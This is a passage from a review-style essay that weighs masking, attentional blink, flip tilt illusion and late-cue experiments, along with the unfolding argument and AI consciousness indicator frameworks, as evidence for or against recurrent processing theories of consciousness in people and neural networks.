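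| Illusory triangle | 200–250 ms | Local recurrence | Much weaker | Weaker, but less so |
| Illusory triangle | 375–475 ms | Wider recurrence, including frontal areas | Weaker | Weaker by the same amount |

The blink also weakened the marker at 200–250 ms, though less than the masks did, so masks are not the only thing that affects local recurrence. The late marker followed people's performance closely.

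The targets also contained an ordinary triangle, made of line segments that lined up on some trials. This let the researchers separate the effect of aligned edges from the effect of the illusion. They trained one classifier on the ordinary triangle and another on the illusory one, then used both to detect the illusory triangle. Any advantage of the second classifier had to come from something specific to the illusion. At 200–250 ms, the mask eliminated this advantage, but the blink did not detectably reduce it. The evidence for this difference between masking and the blink was modest (p = 0.039).

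These results count against treating the loss of local recurrence as the general cause of failing to report a target, because people did equally badly in two conditions that left different amounts of local recurrence intact. The results also weaken the inference from a matched curve. A network tuned to match people's accuracy in the masked condition would automatically match their accuracy in the blink condition, even though the brain's signals at 200–250 ms differ between the two.

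Lamme can accept all of this and still say that people experience the triangle during the blink but fail to keep it long enough to report it. He says the same of people who missed squares in the background of a letter stream. The experiment measured conscious access, the ability to report and use something, and on his theory experience can occur without access. Supporters of global workspace theory would instead call the unreported triangle preconscious. Noorman and colleagues leave the question open and suggest combining their markers with experiments in which people do not have to report anything.

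The masked condition is harder for Lamme's theory to explain. People still detected the illusory triangle better than chance, and their confidence tracked their accuracy as well as it did in the attentional blink, yet the signal specific to the illusion was missing. Either EEG was too coarse to detect a weak remaining signal, or people can become confident about an illusory figure without the stage of recurrence that is supposed to create it. Noorman and colleagues also caution that EEG cannot directly distinguish lateral connections from feedback. They assign the markers to stages based on earlier recordings, some of which do not fit the assignment.

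### Seeing the wrong thing

Removing feedback might change what people see without stopping them from seeing. Zhaoping (2026), in *The dominance of feedback mechanisms for perception in the central visual field*, tested this idea with the flip tilt illusion, in which a pair of dots, one black and one white, on a grey background can look tilted at a right angle to its true tilt. People normally see the illusion only away from the centre of their gaze.

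The illusion arises because many V1 neurons prefer light on one strip of the image and dark on the strip beside it. If a white dot falls on the first strip and a black dot on the second, the neuron responds strongly, even though the line joining the dots runs across the strips. Its response is therefore evidence for the wrong tilt. Other V1 neurons carry information that could correct the mistake. Zhaoping proposes that only part of V1's information passes up in the first sweep, and that higher areas then send feedback to V1 to retrieve the rest. This feedback goes mainly to the part of V1 that handles the centre of gaze. If a mask replaces the dots before the feedback arrives, the illusion should appear at the centre of gaze too.

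Fifteen trained observers saw patterns of dot pairs for 10 to 100 ms, followed by a mask of black and white squares, and reported whether most pairs tilted clockwise or anticlockwise. When both dots in a pair had the same colour, they were right on about 60% of trials at 10 ms. When one dot was black and the other white, they reported the wrong tilt more often than chance at 10 ms (p = 0.004). By 100 ms they were nearly always right.

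Patterns that mixed the two kinds of pair provided a check. When all the pairs had the same true tilt, the misleading signal from the black-and-white pairs opposed the correct signal from the same-colour pairs. When the two kinds tilted in opposite directions, the misleading signal supported the tilt of the same-colour pairs. People who saw the dots for less than 30 ms identified the tilt of the same-colour pairs better when the two kinds tilted in opposite directions. People who saw them for longer identified it better when all the pairs had the same tilt.

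Zhaoping fitted a model in which two signals add up to the total evidence S for the correct tilt after a viewing time t:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−S)), where S(t) = feedforward signal + feedback signal

The feedforward signal for black-and-white pairs approaches −0.48 with a time constant of 16.6 ms. The feedback signal starts after about 16.6 ms and grows more slowly towards 5.97. The fitted values give the following accuracies for these pairs.

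| Viewing time | Feedforward signal | Feedback signal | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | −0.22 | 0.00 | −0.22 | 45% |
| 20 ms | −0.34 | 0.25 | −0.09 | 48% |
| 40 ms | −0.44 | 1.07 | 0.63 | 65% |
| 100 ms | −0.48 | 4.22 | 3.74 | 98% |

A rival model with the same number of adjustable values but only one sweep fitted about four times worse, because its signal never became negative. This rules out that particular feedforward model, but not one in which misleading signals arrive quickly and corrective ones arrive later by another feedforward route. The experiment did not measure feedback, so Zhaoping infers from the timing that the mask disrupted it.

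If observers consciously saw the wrong tilt at 10 ms, a mask can remove feedback without removing conscious experience, which would count against the idea that seeing needs feedback to V1. But observers had to choose between two tilts and did not rate how clearly they saw the dots, so they may have been guessing from misleading unconscious information, which Lamme's theory allows. Lateral recurrence within V1 could also have continued after the mask.

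The edge of the visual field is a more serious problem for a theory that requires feedback to V1, because people see the illusion there with no mask and plenty of time to look. If Zhaoping is right that this feedback is absent or much weaker there, conscious seeing does not depend on it. Lamme could still appeal to lateral recurrence or to loops between higher areas, but then a simulation in which a mask acts through top-down connections to the lowest layer would reveal little about awareness.

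The illusion would also be a good test for networks. A mask that only removes evidence lowers accuracy to chance. For its accuracy to fall below chance and later recover, a network has to form a wrong interpretation and then replace it. A modeller could check whether the network's recurrent loops make that replacement.

### A cue after the mask

A mask might also not prevent awareness permanently. In *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word*, Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues (2026) flashed written words for 12 to 48 ms between strings of symbols. About 215 ms after the word disappeared, people heard a spoken word that was either related to it ("porcupine" after "hedgehog") or unrelated ("automaton"). They then named the written word, said whether it was in capitals, and rated how visible it had been. Some trials had no written word, so the researchers could measure how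 well people's ratings distinguished trials with a word from trials without one.

A related spoken word made people better at naming the written word and at detecting that there had been one. It did not help them say whether the word was in capitals or, in a second experiment, whether it had appeared above or below the centre of the screen. Fifty-one people took part in the first three experiments, and another 72 in four follow-ups.

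When people named the word correctly, they knew less about its appearance after a related cue than after an unrelated one. In the first experiment, they were right about the capitals on 86.3% of trials after a related cue and 92.9% after an unrelated one. In the second, they were right about the position on 85.7% and 98.5%, respectively. This is evidence against the explanation that they glimpsed a few letters and used the cue to work out the rest, as someone who has seen "edg" and hears "porcupine" may think of "hedgehog". If they had done that, they should have known as much about the word's appearance after either kind of cue.

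In the follow-up experiments, people heard either the written word spoken aloud or a meaningless sound. Compared with the meaningless sound, the spoken word improved people's judgements of both the written word's presence and its capitals when it was played before the written word. When it was played after the mask, it improved only their judgements of the written word's presence. Rimsky Robert and colleagues conclude that the spoken cue can bring a word's meaning to awareness after the mask has destroyed the record of how the word looked.

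The effect is smaller than this summary may suggest. Suppose the related cue added trials on which people knew the word but nothing about its capitals, and they guessed the capitals correctly half the time. The fall in accuracy from 92.9% to 86.3% then implies that these were about 15% of the trials on which people named the word correctly. On the rest, people would have known what the word looked like about as often as they did without a related cue. Rimsky Robert and colleagues acknowledge that some glimpsing occurred throughout.

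It is also unclear what the extra detections felt like. A spoken word that matches an unconscious trace might feel familiar, and people might raise their visibility rating for that reason. In the third experiment, the researchers asked for confidence instead of visibility. Confidence in the word rose much more than confidence in the capitals, which shows that people did not think they had seen everything better. This result still does not distinguish a visual experience without detail from a strong hunch that a word was there.

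If the cue does restore awareness, that is a problem for the claim that a mask abolishes awareness by removing recurrence. On Lamme's theory, a target without local recurrence should not become conscious, even with a later cue. Rimsky Robert and colleagues say their findings challenge the theory but are "not definitive proof" against it. They suggest the theory might be revised so that the cue starts recurrent processing in higher visual areas in the temporal lobe, where the word's meaning is still active, even though the mask has disrupted recurrence lower down. Lamme's supporters would then have to assume that the mask had also prevented this higher recurrence at first, and explain which extra loops make a meaning that is already present conscious. Rimsky Robert and colleagues consider this version possible but less straightforward.

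Under the revised theory, the decisive recurrence might lie near the top of the network, as in Tang and colleagues' model, where target and mask interact only in one late layer. Modellers could test whether this layer can recover the target by giving the network a related input after the mask. If the network then identified the word but lost its position, it would reproduce the human dissociation. However, a network can also lose position because its top layer never represented it.

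### A feedforward system that behaves the same

Better behavioural tests may never show whether recurrent activity makes a system conscious. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) argue in *The unfolding argument* that no behavioural result can support a theory that identifies consciousness with recurrent structure, such as Lamme's. Scientists rely on reports and other responses to find out what people are conscious of. In principle, however, any recurrent system can be unrolled into a feedforward system that gives the same responses, and an experiment that records only responses cannot distinguish the two. Pointing to the recurrent activity inside one of them does not help, because the question is whether that activity makes a system conscious.

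If the feedforward system is conscious, Lamme is wrong that recurrence is necessary for consciousness. If it is not, the difference between it and the recurrent system never shows in their behavior, and Doerig and colleagues conclude that Lamme's theory lies outside science.

The argument applies to every behavioural result in this section. If a recurrent network matched people's accuracy, their reports of seeing, the flip tilt illusion and the effect of a late cue, an unrolled version with an input at every copy would match them too. The modest conclusion about awareness can still hold, because the unrolled version carries out the same computation. The bold conclusion cannot rest on behaviour if its supporters also hold that the unrolled version is unaware because it has no loops.

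One reply is that researchers do not need to test a theory on every system it covers. No participant in a masking experiment is a feedforward twin, and researchers can vary recurrence in people, using masks or magnetic brain stimulation, to see whether reports vary with it. If reports always vary with recurrence, that is a reason to believe the theory and to apply it to systems that researchers cannot test directly. In a related 2020 reply to Doerig and colleagues, Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun rejected a purely behaviourist or functionalist approach to consciousness. Lamme similarly wants to count neural evidence equally with behaviour.

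This reply saves the theory as a claim about people but leaves open what recurrence contributes. In people, the physical loops and the computation they perform always occur together. If masks remove both, the data fit a theory on which the loops themselves matter and a theory on which only the computation does. The two theories imply different answers about whether the unrolled network is aware, and no experiment on people distinguishes between them.

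Another reply is that the unrolled system needs so many more units that a brain of limited size could not use it to process a picture for very long. Complex behaviour from a small system is therefore some evidence of recurrence. That evidence is useful when we cannot see inside the system, but a modeller who wrote the network's code already knows that it has loops.

### Recurrence as an indicator

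Some researchers assess a system's inner workings directly. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) assume as a working hypothesis that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. They derive properties to look for in an AI system from each of several scientific theories of consciousness. A system with more of these properties is a better candidate for consciousness.

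"Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence: Insights from the Science of Consciousness" derives two properties from Lamme's theory. The first is that the parts of the system that process input use algorithmic recurrence, meaning that they apply the same operation repeatedly, as when a network passes information through the same weights several times. The second is that these parts produce organised, integrated representations of the scene. BLnet has the first property. B-U, its unrolled relative with separate weights for each copy, does not, although an unrolled copy that kept BLnet's weights would. The feedforward twin in the unfolding argument can therefore count as recurrent, because this definition does not require a physical loop.

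This approach gives little weight to behavioural matches, because developers can train a system to imitate people without giving it the processes that produce the behaviour in people. A human-like masking curve is not on the list of properties. It could be indirect evidence for the second property if the experiment showed that the network's recurrent connections separate figures from their background, but a modeller would learn more from decoding the layers. Butlin and colleagues (2025) still derive indicators from theories in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*.

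The Digital Consciousness Model gives behaviour a larger role. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) combine 13 views of consciousness, which they call stances, and use evidence to update the probability of consciousness under each one. The evidence starts with 206 indicators, which are properties of a system that experts can judge fairly directly. The indicators provide evidence about 20 broader features, including recurrent processing, and the features provide evidence about consciousness. The final figure is an average over the stances, weighted by how plausible a small group of experts found each one.

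Some of the indicators concern performance, such as a system's ability to solve visual puzzles, which counts as evidence of intelligence. One of the less formal stances treats a system as conscious if it seems like a person to people who interact with it. How much behaviour counts therefore depends on the stance. Shiller and colleagues also warn that human-like behaviour in a model may have a very different explanation from the same behaviour in a person, and they treat no single indicator as necessary or sufficient. Their results weigh against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively. They also give results for humans, chickens and ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, but not for any recurrent vision network.

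Both approaches have to decide how much recurrence is enough. Shiller and colleagues note that trivial systems can satisfy most theories of consciousness if one reads the theories' requirements loosely, and they say that recurrent processing theories still lack necessary and sufficient conditions. The single unit that feeds half of its activity back to itself is recurrent, but hardly anyone would call it a candidate for awareness. The requirement for organised representations is meant to exclude such cases, and a masking experiment could contribute something here.

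How strongly a matched curve supports the claim that a network has some property depends on how often networks without that property would also match people. Suppose, with invented figures, that a modeller thinks there is a 30% chance that a network's loops organise a scene as the visual cortex does. A Type A masking curve would appear in 80% of networks that do this and in 60% of those that don't, because simple competition also produces it. Finding the curve would raise the estimate only to about 36%. The reversal in the flip tilt illusion would appear in half of the networks that organise scenes this way and a tenth of the rest, so finding that instead would raise the estimate to about 68%. Both estimates concern only what the loops do. A conclusion about awareness would also require a theory that links that kind of organisation to experience.
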